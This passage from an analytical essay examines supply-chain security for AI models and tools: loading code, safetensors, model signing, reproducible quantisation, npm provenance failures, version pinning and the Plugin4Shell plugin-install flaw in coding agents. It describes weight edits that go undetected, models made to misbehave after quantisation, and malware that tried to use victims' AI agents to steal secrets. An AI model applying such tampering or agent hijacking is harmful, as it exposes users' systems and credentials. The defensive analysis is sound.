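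None of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied isolates the Python code that runs during loading from the rest of the user's computer. Only Hugging Face had thorough automatic scanning, but its scanners mainly check model files for dangerous content. When the researchers ran the same kinds of scanner on their collected repositories, the scanners flagged nothing in the loading code. General code-checking tools did find weaknesses there. Semgrep, for example, flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, most often for unsafe deserialisation. These weaknesses were mainly signs of careless programming, and the study did not establish that any of the code was malicious.

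That leaves the user to decide whether to set trust_remote_code, and many don't understand the choice. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions of the option and a similar one in PyTorch. Some developers thought trust_remote_code only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model. Developers who understood the danger sometimes copied the repository and edited the code to avoid running it as supplied, which is safer but makes later updates harder.

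### Why this lesson spread further than others

Much of the progress came through control over a few libraries. Most people who load a model never choose a file format. They call a library function that chooses for them, so Hugging Face could move a large part of the field to safetensors by changing transformers. PyTorch could do the same with its loader. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects built on different frameworks, including Keras and TensorFlow, often download models through the same few Hugging Face functions. Hugging Face could use these functions to do more, such as show a warning whenever a program requests a flagged model.

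The remaining gaps mostly fit this explanation. Pickle is still used where a library such as Flair overrides the default, and in old repositories that nobody has converted. A new default also applies only to people who update. Digregorio and colleagues found that 2023 versions of Keras still had far more downloads than most newer releases, long after a version with important security fixes had come out.

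Speed probably helped too. In 2023 EleutherAI described safetensors as around 100 times faster to load on an ordinary processor. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program must read a whole pickle file before it can use any of the weights, whereas it can map a safetensors file straight into memory. Saving in safetensors takes some extra work, but this is worthwhile for shared models, because a publisher saves a model once and thousands of people may load it. Someone who saves their own model repeatedly during training has less reason to switch.

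GGUF's developers designed it for fast loading and for running compressed models, and it moved well over 100,000 models into a format other than pickle without any security campaign. A practical advantage can therefore spread a safer format by itself, but it isn't essential. PyTorch made the restricted loader the default even though it gave users no extra speed and broke some of their models. That took about two years from the loader's first release, compared with about one for safetensors. Two cases are too few to prove that speed made the difference, but the gap is what one would expect if developers adopt a safeguard more readily when it also makes their work easier.

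Hugging Face also had a business reason to act, because it depends on people feeling able to download files from strangers. A serious outbreak of malicious models would hurt the company as well as its users. Looking back in 2026, Hugging Face called pickle "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding" that would become unacceptable once open sharing was central to the field. The people who accepted that risk knew the danger, which fits the externality explanation better than the idea that they had forgotten it.

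The option to run a model's own code poses the strongest challenge to the idea that a good default is enough. The transformers library controls this option centrally and leaves it off by default, as a security engineer would want. Yet the number of new Hugging Face repositories with such code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Users lose nothing by switching to safetensors, but if they refuse to run a new model's code, they usually can't use the model until someone adds its design to the library.

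## Signatures and reproducible builds for models

A safetensors file can't run code when opened, but the format doesn't show who made the weights or whether anyone has changed them since. An intruder who gets into a publisher's model hub account or a company's model storage can replace the weights with others that load just as safely. A signature can expose the replacement. A reproducible build can show that the file came from the source its publisher names, which a signature can't.

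AI developers have had a good tool for signing models since 2025, but there is little evidence that many users check the signatures. The most popular compressed models also don't include enough information for an outsider to rebuild them reliably.

### How model signing works

A model usually comes as a folder of files, with the weights often split into several parts. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification sets out a common way to sign the whole folder. Its publisher is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, which released version 1.0 in April 2025. Model publishers can sign with a private key that they look after themselves, or use Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to store one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works:

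1. The publisher, or the publisher's automated training job, proves its identity by logging in through an existing account.
2. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate for that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The signing tool computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so that a company can notice if an insider releases a model in its name.
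5. The publisher uploads the model together with the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry.
6. A user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature came from the identity they expected.

The identity check in the last step is essential because anyone with a suitable account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. A user who confirms only that a signature is valid learns very little.

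NVIDIA, which helped to develop the tool, signs the models in its NGC catalogue in the OpenSSF format. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models elsewhere. Signature checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that organisations running models still have to set up verification by hand.

Sigstore's developers had hoped to make signing and verification more automatic. They designed the tool so that model hubs could verify signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page, and a library such as PyTorch could sign a model whenever someone saved it. Signing could then spread the way safetensors did.

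### What makes publishers sign

The best figures on signing at Hugging Face are from 2023 and concern an older kind of signature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compares Hugging Face with PyPI, Maven Central (the main registry for Java) and Docker Hub (which distributes container images, each bundling a program with everything it needs to run). It compares these four because their signing rules differed. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. PyPI made its signing feature less visible in 2018 and withdrew it in May 2023. Docker Hub had its own signing tool, and Hugging Face accepted signatures without taking a position on them.

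The researchers examined about 475,000 packages that had at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. They measured how many releases were signed and whether the signatures were valid. They also looked for changes in the six months after new registry rules, publicised attacks and new security standards.

| Registry | Approach to signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those |
|---|---|---|---|
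| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with its own tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The Hugging Face figures count commits, which are saved changes to a repository, not whole models. Of the 2.02 million commits in 2023, about 1,240 were signed and only 296 had a valid signature, or roughly one in every 6,800 commits. A signed commit also gives less assurance than a signed model, because a repository can contain both signed and unsigned commits.

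Outsiders could not check even these signatures. Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, and its engineers declined to share them with the researchers, who had to rely on the "verified" label on the website. Users also had to trust the hub, although much of the purpose of a signature is to make that trust unnecessary.

Registry rules had by far the clearest effect on how many people signed. Signing fell at PyPI after the 2018 change, and Maven Central, which requires signatures, had a much higher signing rate than any registry that didn't. Docker Hub's tool improved signature quality by blocking faulty signatures at upload, but 99% of releases there still had no signature.

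Publicised attacks had no detectable effect on software signing. SolarWinds had no clear effect at any registry. In April 2019, a breach of Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there didn't rise until early 2020, after the site had started to show more information about each image.

SolarWinds is a poor test of whether people learn from attacks. The tampered update had a genuine signature, so a maintainer who understood the case had no particular reason to start signing. The Docker Hub breach is a better test, since signing can help users detect changes that an intruder makes on a registry. The study's data also begin ten years after Maven Central introduced its signing rule, so they can't show what happened when the rule took effect. But the gap between 97% and 1% is too large to be explained by Java developers being unusually careful.

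Organisational forgetting does not explain this well. If people had forgotten why signing matters, a major breach should have reminded them. Hugging Face was also close to normal practice in 2023, because PyPI's signing rate was almost as low.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that, outside Maven Central, a release was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier release of the same package had one, a pattern that may matter for models. They suggest that the main barrier is the effort of getting started. It may also be that some maintainers care about signing and others don't, in which case easier tools would help less than one might expect from the figure.

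### Is Sigstore easy enough?

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 security practitioners at 13 companies. Thirteen of the practitioners worked for organisations that used Sigstore, and six of those organisations had not signed anything before. Eight interviewees praised its ease of use, and several were glad they no longer had to manage and distribute keys.

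The most common complaints, each raised by six people, were about the public log, the documentation, and slow service or limits on the number of signatures. A public log can reveal details of software that a company wants to keep private, and it doesn't suit networks cut off from the internet. An AI company with an unreleased model might well have the same worries. It could sign with its own keys instead, but it would then have to look after them.

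Eight of the interviewees used the log, three of them only in a trial, and hardly anyone mentioned monitoring it. This is a serious gap because the log can reveal a rogue release only if somebody checks it. The researchers recruited interviewees through personal contacts and a steering committee for a related security project, so the typical developer is probably less keen on signing than this group.

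### Checking a model before it runs

Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of computers. Before a container starts, Kubernetes can check the image's hash and signature and refuse to run it if either is wrong. KServe, a popular tool for running models on Kubernetes, usually keeps the model outside the image. A helper program downloads the weights from a model hub or online storage after these checks.

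Those checks can therefore cover the program that runs the model but not the model itself. Kubernetes receives only the address of the weights, and whoever controls the storage can change the files at that address. Kliukovkin, who contributes code to KServe, has proposed that the helper program check the weights, since it handles every byte of the download. It would compare the files with an expected hash, verify an OpenSSF signature, or do both.

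Under the proposal, the helper would have to refuse any model that lacks a signature, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. The helper would also check the model's name and, where possible, its version, because the attacker could substitute an older model that the same publisher had signed. KServe's developers were still reviewing the design in July 2026. Red Hat already ships a tool that verifies models before they start, but administrators have to apply it to each deployment.

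An obvious objection to hashing models is the time it takes, because the largest models take up hundreds of gigabytes. Kliukovkin measured download times for files of different sizes with and without hashing.

| File size | Download only | Hashing during download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s (7.0% longer) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s (53.4% longer) |

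Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor could hash data much faster than the data arrived. Hashing afterwards meant reading the file a second time. Much of the 14 GB file was still in memory, but the computer had to read the 140 GB file from disk again.

These tests used one computer with a fairly slow disk, and the larger file arrived at only about 63 MB a second. Hashing could add more to the delivery time on a system that loads models many times faster. Kliukovkin also didn't measure how long it takes to verify the signature itself, though that time doesn't grow with the size of the model. Still, the results weaken the argument that models are too big to verify, because most of the extra time comes from a design choice that developers can avoid.

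Another solution is to put the model in its own container image, so that the existing checks can cover it. KServe's developers have accepted code for this, although the checking tools still need extra configuration. The change also saves time on later starts. A computer that had already run the 140 GB model could start another copy in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when KServe had to download the weights again, but the first start took about twice as long as an ordinary download. Companies that often start new copies of a model therefore have a practical reason to switch, much as faster loading gave people a reason to use safetensors.

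### Rebuilding a quantised model

Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation stores them less precisely, typically in about 4 bits each, so the model fits on an ordinary computer. In the GGUF format, the quantising program divides the weights into small blocks and sets a scale for each block. It stores each weight as a small whole number, and multiplying that number by the scale gives roughly the original weight.

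Someone other than the developer usually quantises a model, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the file that people run. The person who quantised it can sign the new file, but that signature proves only who made it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantiser could just as easily sign a tampered file. To connect the file to the original weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and compare hashes.

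Liu and Tsai measured how often this is possible. They define the Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR) as:

IVR = files that an outsider can rebuild exactly ÷ files examined

A study took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF model file. For one file in each of the remaining 198, it checked for the original weights, the quantising program's version and build details, and any calibration file. A calibration file records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text.

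None of the 198 repositories had all four, so the IVR was zero. Independent tests have reproduced over 96% of packages in Debian 12. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the Debian figure counts successful rebuilds while the GGUF figure counts adequate records. GGUF has no field for build details, so any file whose publisher didn't supply them elsewhere automatically failed. Up to 148 repositories had the weights and calibration data available, and 19 named the program version in their descriptions.

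Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by the same publisher. With only the information the publisher had provided, one file matched. After they added two missing settings, seven matched on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, and five on ARM processors, which recent Macs use.

One setting was the precision of each part of the model. The publisher's label, "Q4_K_M", refers to a standard mixture of precisions, but in some models the publisher had kept certain parts more precise than the standard requires. The other setting controls how the quantising program rounds. A compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, so that the computer rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference can make the program choose a different scale and store different weights.

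In a separate test, turning that combined step off made the results identical on both types of processor for all four formats. The effect on quality was too small to distinguish from zero. Yet by September 2026 the developers of llama.cpp, the program behind most of these files, had not accepted a proposed change to make quantisation consistent this way. The one file that never matched came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapted itself to the processor of the machine it was built on.

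One publisher's files show that a zero score doesn't mean rebuilding is impossible, though they can't show how many of the 198 would match with the right settings. For new files, a compiler setting and a short record of how the publisher made the file would fix much of the problem, so poor technical fit is a weak excuse.

An exact match is valuable because, if honest rebuilds can differ, a verifier has to tolerate some changed weights, and an attacker can hide tampering among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small random changes to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could go unnoticed by a verifier who doesn't know the build settings. A few well-chosen changes can have more effect than random ones. By making small edits to the weights for a single word, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical tests didn't detect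 the edits.

Rebuilding can't help if the original weights are malicious. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantisation, and correctly rebuilding the quantised model from those weights would reproduce the attack.

### Why training is much harder to repeat

Liu and Tsai could not reproduce even the calibration file exactly. They used the same model and sample text and the stated version of the program, but none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones. The typical difference was only about 0.006%. Still, quantising the model with the new file changed 141 of its 335 blocks of stored numbers.

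Publishers can avoid this by releasing the calibration file and its hash, so that everyone starts from the same values. A similar approach doesn't work for training, because the weights it produces are what a verifier wants to check. Training also involves far more computation than calibration, so the rounding differences that Cesarano and Monperrus describe have more opportunities to build up.

Repeating a large training run could also cost about as much as the original, and many developers don't release their training data. A more realistic option is for the training job to produce signed provenance, perhaps using special hardware that can certify which program ran on which data. Users would then have to trust the hardware and its operators, which they wouldn't need to do if they could repeat the training themselves.

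### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Recent attacks on npm make it reasonable to doubt whether AI services should adopt signatures and provenance if attackers can get valid ones.

The clearest example is the attack on TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript libraries for building websites. TanStack's *Postmortem* reports that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, without stealing an npm password or access token. The malware stole cloud credentials and other keys from people who installed it. According to Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026), the malware also used stolen npm credentials to infect other packages that the victims maintained.

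The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. GitHub's build service ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it, and the code wrote malicious files to a cache that TanStack's own builds also used. When TanStack's release job started, it loaded those files. The malware then read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) explains that the malicious releases had valid certificates and provenance naming TanStack's repository, release job and release branch, so they appeared on npm to come from TanStack. The job's normal publishing step had not run, because some tests had failed. SLSA level 3 requires isolated builds, which are meant to prevent this kind of attack.

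None of the techniques in the TanStack attack was new. The security advisory, reproduced by GitLab, attributes the attack to "three known vulnerability classes". The advisory's references, listed by the security company Corgea, include a May 2024 article on poisoning GitHub's build caches and a March 2025 attack from which the TanStack attacker copied the method for reading the token. heise's *After cyberattacks* reported that TanStack later admitted it had been too careless.

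GitHub could have made the mistake harder to commit. In July 2026, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described new limits on shared caches. GitHub also announced that from 2 December it would block the type of automatic job that the attacker had exploited in public repositories, with some exceptions. The article on cache poisoning was more than two years old by then, so the safer default came long after the warning, as it had with Word macros.

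### A repository name with a new owner

npm's Trusted Publishing feature, which became generally available in July 2025, was a response to the theft of long-lived publishing credentials. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which job may publish a package. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges this for permission to publish that expires within minutes.

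Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reported that the security company Bloom found a serious flaw in how npm identified the repository. npm checked the repository's name but not its permanent ID number, although GitHub's token contained both. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could often claim the old name, create a job with the right file name and publish new versions of the package. Those versions would have valid provenance from the attacker's repository.

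Bloom carried out the full attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. Nobody knows whether criminals used the flaw. Bloom also sees a growing risk from AI agents that install packages automatically, though it sells protection against such risks. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom says it stopped one customer's agent from installing an exposed package. An exposed package isn't necessarily malicious.

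Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new Trusted Publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't say whether it had also tied setups already in use to their repositories' permanent identities.

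npm had trusted a name, the same mistake that made dependency confusion possible. GitHub had even dealt with this problem elsewhere. In April, about six weeks before Bloom's report, GitHub (2026) announced that it was adding permanent IDs to the part of its tokens that cloud services check, because a new owner could take over an old name. The company hadn't forgotten the lesson, but it had not applied it everywhere.

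### What provenance proves

Valid provenance proves that a build job with a particular identity signed the package's build record. It doesn't prove that the source code was safe, that the job was free of malware or that the repository still belonged to the same people. Users also need to decide which identity to accept, since a valid record from the wrong one doesn't protect them.

In June 2026, attackers put credential-stealing malware in more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages, all of which had valid provenance. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, found that the provenance record correctly named a temporary branch instead of the main one, so anyone who accepted releases only from the main branch would have rejected the packages. Similarly, checking a repository's permanent ID would have prevented the takeover that Bloom demonstrated.

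Stricter rules of this kind would not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the provenance listed the correct repository and branch. An independent rebuild might have stopped it, because the malware came from the cache, not the published source code, and a clean build should have produced different packages. This is a good reason to use reproducible builds alongside signatures, and it applies equally to quantised models.

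Model signing could fail in the same ways as npm's provenance. Sigstore lets an automated training job sign a model with a short-lived identity, so an intruder inside that job could obtain a valid signature for altered weights. But an attacker who can only replace files in a company's storage has no access to the job's identity. Signatures would expose that attack if someone checked them before the model ran.

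## Fixed versions for models, plugins and AI packages

A valid signature shows who released a file, but the same publisher may have signed dozens of versions, some of them flawed or malicious. Pinning fixes which version a user gets. Most AI tools let users pin a version, but they usually fetch the newest one by default. In September 2026, researchers showed that four leading coding agents accepted pins without checking what they had installed.

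### How a package manager keeps to a version

With npm, pinning works like this:

1. The developer lists the packages a project needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions, such as 1.4 or any later release that starts with 1.
2. npm picks a version of each package, and of everything those packages depend on, and writes its choices to a lockfile. Each entry gives the exact version, the download address and a hash.
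3. The developer stores the lockfile with the source code, so that colleagues and build machines install from the same list.
4. At the next installation, npm computes the hash of every file it downloads and stops if one differs from the lockfile.

Without the final check, a lockfile would specify what to install but not enforce it. npm also forbids publishers from reusing a version number, so two people who install version 1.4.2 of a package should get the same file.

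Much of the AI supply chain runs on Git instead, the version-control system behind GitHub and Hugging Face. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its files and history, so the hash always refers to the same files. People rarely type a 40-character hash, so Git also has branches and tags, which are labels attached to commits. The main branch moves whenever someone adds a commit to it. A tag such as "v1.2" normally stays on the same commit, but anyone with enough access to the repository can move it. Users who request v1.2 therefore trust everyone who can move that tag, now or later. Container images have movable tags too.

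### Models that change under the same name

A program that loads a model with Hugging Face's transformers library usually gives only the model's name. The library then downloads the latest commit on the main branch. Programmers can ask for a particular revision, but the files can still change if that revision is a branch or tag rather than a commit hash.

An unpinned model may therefore behave differently next month even if nobody has changed the program that uses it. The risk is greater when the user turns on trust_remote_code, because a new commit can then also change the Python code that runs on the user's computer. The library warns users when it downloads new code files and suggests pinning a revision. Bandit, a tool that checks Python programs for security mistakes, has flagged unpinned Hugging Face downloads since 2025.

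Developers who pin a model have to decide when to move to a newer version, and Hugging Face gives them little information for that decision. Most ordinary packages use semantic versioning, in which the number indicates how big a change is. Version 2.4.2 should only fix bugs in 2.4.1, while 3.0.0 may break programs that worked before. Hugging Face has no official version numbers, so publishers put them in the model's name if they use them at all. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. Neither the version in the name nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of the changes to weight files.

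Version numbers did not help much where publishers used them. Major versions had more types of change than minor ones (an average of 31 against 10), but Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference in the kinds of change. They suspect that publishers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Hugging Face keeps the full commit history, so users can see that a weight file has changed, but they often can't tell why or whether the change matters to them.

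Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the resulting models on Hugging Face. A later study, *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025), looked at whether fixes reach Hugging Face. Across 325 families of models, related activity on Hugging Face followed activity on GitHub by an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, work on the two sites overlapped little, and one site was often inactive while the other stayed active. The study measured when changes happened but didn't trace each change from one site to the other, so it can't show how many fixes never arrived. It proposes that publishers link each set of weights to the exact commit of the code behind it.

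Researchers have studied changes to models more closely than how many users pin a version. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed code that loads flagged models, and their results suggest that strict pinning is unusual, but they do not give a rate.

### MCP servers and plugins at their newest version

An agent typically starts a local MCP server by running a command from a settings file. Published instructions often name an npm or PyPI package with no version, or with "latest", so the package manager chooses the version, normally the newest. This exposed users of postmark-mcp, a server that let agents send email. In September 2025, after a series of harmless releases, its publisher added a line of code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. Users who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the change automatically.

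Professional developers have made the same choice. In April 2026, GitHub's Copilot agent proposed a change to a project that ran its MCP software from six container images. *Pin all MCP container images to SHA-256 digests; replace floating tags* (2026) reported that the project fetched all six by movable tag and had no hash for any of them. One tag pointed to new content whenever the developers of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, promoted a new long-term version. The maintainers closed the proposal, but by June the project required hashes. *chore* (pelikhan, 2026), a routine version update, added the required hash for a new release of GitHub's own MCP server.

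Pinning can't stop an MCP server on someone else's computer from changing its behaviour. Red Hat's August 2026 guide for plugin developers notes that a plugin may pin the server's address, but the operator can still change what the server returns without altering the plugin.

Plugins usually come straight from Git. A marketplace is often just a catalogue file that lists where to fetch each plugin. When GitHub (2026) released Copilot's command-line agent to the general public in February, it told users to install plugins by naming the repository and its owner. A version from about July added a setting that pins a plugin to an exact commit.

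Accounts conflict on whether Claude Code plugins can be pinned to a version. Red Hat wrote that Claude Code's marketplace had no version pinning or hashes, and that anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was then on the default branch. Yet the Plugin4Shell research, described below, had already found a flaw in how Claude Code handled pinned plugins. Both are probably partly right, in that a catalogue's maintainer can pin its entries but doesn't have to, and users of an unpinned entry get the default branch. Some catalogues are stricter, such as a public collection of Copilot plugins that requires a full commit hash with every submission.

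There seems to be no reliable survey of how many people run MCP servers or plugins at a fixed version. The best available guide is the default settings, which mostly use the newest version.

### From a moved tag to LiteLLM

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as tests and releases. Developers build these jobs partly from actions, which are ready-made steps written by other people, and usually select an action by its tag. GitHub had long warned in its documentation that only a full commit hash fixes an action to one version.

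In March 2025, attackers gained control of tj-actions/changed-files, an action that more than 23,000 repositories used to list the files a change affects. They moved nearly all its version tags to a malicious commit, which copied passwords and keys from the build machine's memory into the job's log, where anyone could read them if the project was public. Jobs that selected the action by an older commit hash kept running the old code.

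A year later, other attackers used moved tags against Trivy, a popular free tool that scans software for known flaws. Its developer, Aqua Security, had just been through another breach. In that breach, according to Pillar Security, an intruder used a stolen token to delete 97 releases, make the repository private and publish a malicious editor extension, all in under 45 minutes. The extension tried to use the victim's AI coding agents to collect sensitive information. Aqua replaced its credentials afterwards, but not all at once, which left the attackers a way back in.

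On 19 March 2026, attackers moved almost every version tag of Trivy's GitHub action to code that stole credentials. They also published a malicious release of Trivy itself. LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, ran Trivy in its build process without specifying a fixed version. The malware took the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish on PyPI, and on 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The second ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

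A bug in the malware exposed the attack within hours. A developer at FutureSearch was using an AI code editor, which started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM. The package manager fetched the new release, and the malware in it started so many copies of itself that the computer ran out of memory. PyPI then blocked the package.

LiteLLM's developers might have avoided this attack by pinning the version of their scanner. Their official container image was safe because they had pinned the Python packages inside it. Pinning what ships to customers but not the tools that run on the build machine seems to be a common oversight. It is hard to call this a lesson that failed to carry over to AI, though, because LiteLLM's release process was ordinary software engineering, and even the security-focused companies that Williams and Migues studied had made little progress on verifying components before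 a build used them.

### Four agents that did not check their pins

Plugin4Shell is closer to a failure by AI developers in particular. On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed the same flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent could install a plugin that a marketplace had reviewed and pinned to a specific commit. The agent requested that commit from Git and reported success if the command finished without an error. It never checked that the files on disk matched the commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make Git supply different files while the agent still showed the approved hash.

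According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, it takes one line of code to make an agent look up which commit it has on disk and stop unless that commit matches the pin. npm makes this check at the end of an installation.

The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, but that is realistic. A plugin's author could turn dishonest, lose an account to a thief or hand the project to someone else. AIR Security had earlier taken over the repositories behind 925 skills, which 134,000 agents were using. (AIR sells its own screened marketplace, so it gains from alarm about open ones.)

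Sakis (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attack may not require any action from the victim. An attacker could release a harmless update, wait for the marketplace to approve and pin it, and then replace the files with malicious ones. The next automatic update would install them.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

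| Agent | Vendor's response | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed from version 2.1.179, though the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI listed the new check in its release notes, and AIR verified it on 12 August | Fixed from version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub said its hosting service blocks the technique | No fix reported |
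| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product | No fix planned |

GitHub is right that Copilot users are protected if their plugins are on GitHub, but its documentation allows marketplaces on any online Git service. Digital Matters also notes that the Copilot manual says later changes to a repository's branches don't affect pinned plugins, which was wrong for plugins on some other services. Marketplaces could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, as the strict Copilot collection does. AIR Security objects that this would exclude services the agents officially support, and that it wouldn't help with Gemini CLI, where the mistake was at a different step.

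By 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security notice, and the flaw had no number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Nobody had reported a real attack. Still, a company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install Claude Code 2.1.179 quickly.

All four vendors knew about pinning, since they had built it into their products. They left out the check, which users can't see because a pin looks the same with or without it until somebody attacks. An oversight is a more plausible reason than cost, since the check takes only one line, and the idea that old safeguards don't fit AI can't explain the omission. Anthropic's quick repair is consistent with an oversight. Copilot is harder to explain this way, because GitHub still had no reported fix three months after AIR told all four vendors in June.

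### The case against pinning

Pinning delays security fixes, which could put users of MCP servers at risk. In October 2026, Divya reported in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* that 118 MCP servers had verified flaws, with an average of more than two per server. Anyone who has pinned one of these servers will keep its flaws until they update the pin, even after the developer has fixed them. For a small team that rarely checks its dependencies, a known, unpatched flaw may well be more dangerous than a malicious release.

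Pinning a component doesn't pin the components it uses. A GitHub action that a developer has selected by hash may call another action by tag. The tj-actions breach seems to have started this way, after attackers compromised an action called reviewdog, which one of the tj-actions project's own jobs selected by tag. In Semgrep's *Speedrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide*, an engineer who set out to require hashes across a company found it "kind of annoying" to make everyone pin every indirect dependency. The engineer suggested exempting actions that use only immutable releases, a GitHub feature that stops publishers from moving a version's tag after release.

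In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) make the strongest case against pinning direct dependencies. They simulated which versions npm would have chosen at different times in the past. As expected, projects that pinned their direct dependencies kept more outdated and vulnerable packages. More surprisingly, in projects with many dependencies, pinning the direct ones increased exposure to malicious updates. The researchers attribute this to how npm resolves conflicts. For example, if a project pins an old version of a package and another component needs a newer one, npm installs both, and the newer copy can still change.

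A complete lockfile avoids much of this problem for a finished application because it also covers indirect dependencies. It doesn't help package maintainers protect their users, because npm normally ignores the lockfiles of the packages it installs. Hao He and colleagues therefore propose changes to npm that would let maintainers pin dependencies collectively.

Their argument applies especially to MCP servers. Someone who starts a server directly from npm may specify its exact version and still get newly selected versions of its dependencies. The developer at FutureSearch received the malicious LiteLLM release in a similar way, through a server that depended on it. To fix the dependencies' versions as well, the user needs a lockfile for the whole server, or a container image selected by its hash, which fixes all the contents.

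### Updating after a delay

Supporters of pinning reply that projects can pin versions and still update them regularly. Programs such as Dependabot and Renovate check for new releases and propose a change to the lockfile, which developers can test before accepting. Developers can also set a waiting period. In September 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm, added a setting to ignore releases younger than a chosen age. Dependabot has a similar delay for routine updates but doesn't apply it to fixes for known vulnerabilities.

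A delay works well against attackers who steal a publishing token, because they tend to act fast and get caught fast. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for only hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out. A patient insider, however, can outlast the delay. A week would not have been enough for event-stream, whose malicious dependency went undetected for about seven weeks, or for XZ, whose backdoor went undetected for about five.

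If everyone waited, there might also be nobody left to discover the malware. The LiteLLM case gives this objection some weight, because a victim raised the alarm. However, security companies also scan new packages as they appear, and a delay gives them time to report what they find before most users install the packages. The exception for security fixes matters too, because attackers were exploiting Log4Shell on a large scale within days, and holding back every update for a week would have left users exposed during those attacks.

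Waiting before adopting a new version is less useful for model weights, because a behaviour hidden in the weights might go unnoticed for months, whereas a scanner can spot a suspicious function in a pickle file within minutes. Waiting suits plugins better. A marketplace operator could hold each new commit for a few days before moving the pin, with an exception for urgent repairs, and agents that already update themselves would then pick up the new version without any effort from users. The protection would still depend on the agent checking that it had received the commit it requested.

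## What registries and marketplaces check before publication

Someone still has to decide whether a pinned version is safe. Few people read a package or plugin before installing it, so most rely on the checks the registry or marketplace ran before listing it. npm is the usual benchmark for these checks because attackers have targeted it so often and it added its controls one at a time.

### How npm's controls arrived

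When npm opened in 2010, a username and password were enough to publish a package. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) gives the dates of the controls that followed. The table pairs each control with an earlier incident that exposed the weakness, though the incident didn't always prompt the change.

| Control | Year | Years after launch | Earlier incident |
|---|---|---|---|
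| Optional two-factor login | 2017 | 7 | A researcher used leaked and easily guessed passwords to gain access to about 14% of packages (2017) |
| Compulsory two-factor login for the most popular packages | 2022 | 12 | Attackers hijacked the packages ua-parser-js, coa and rc (2021) |
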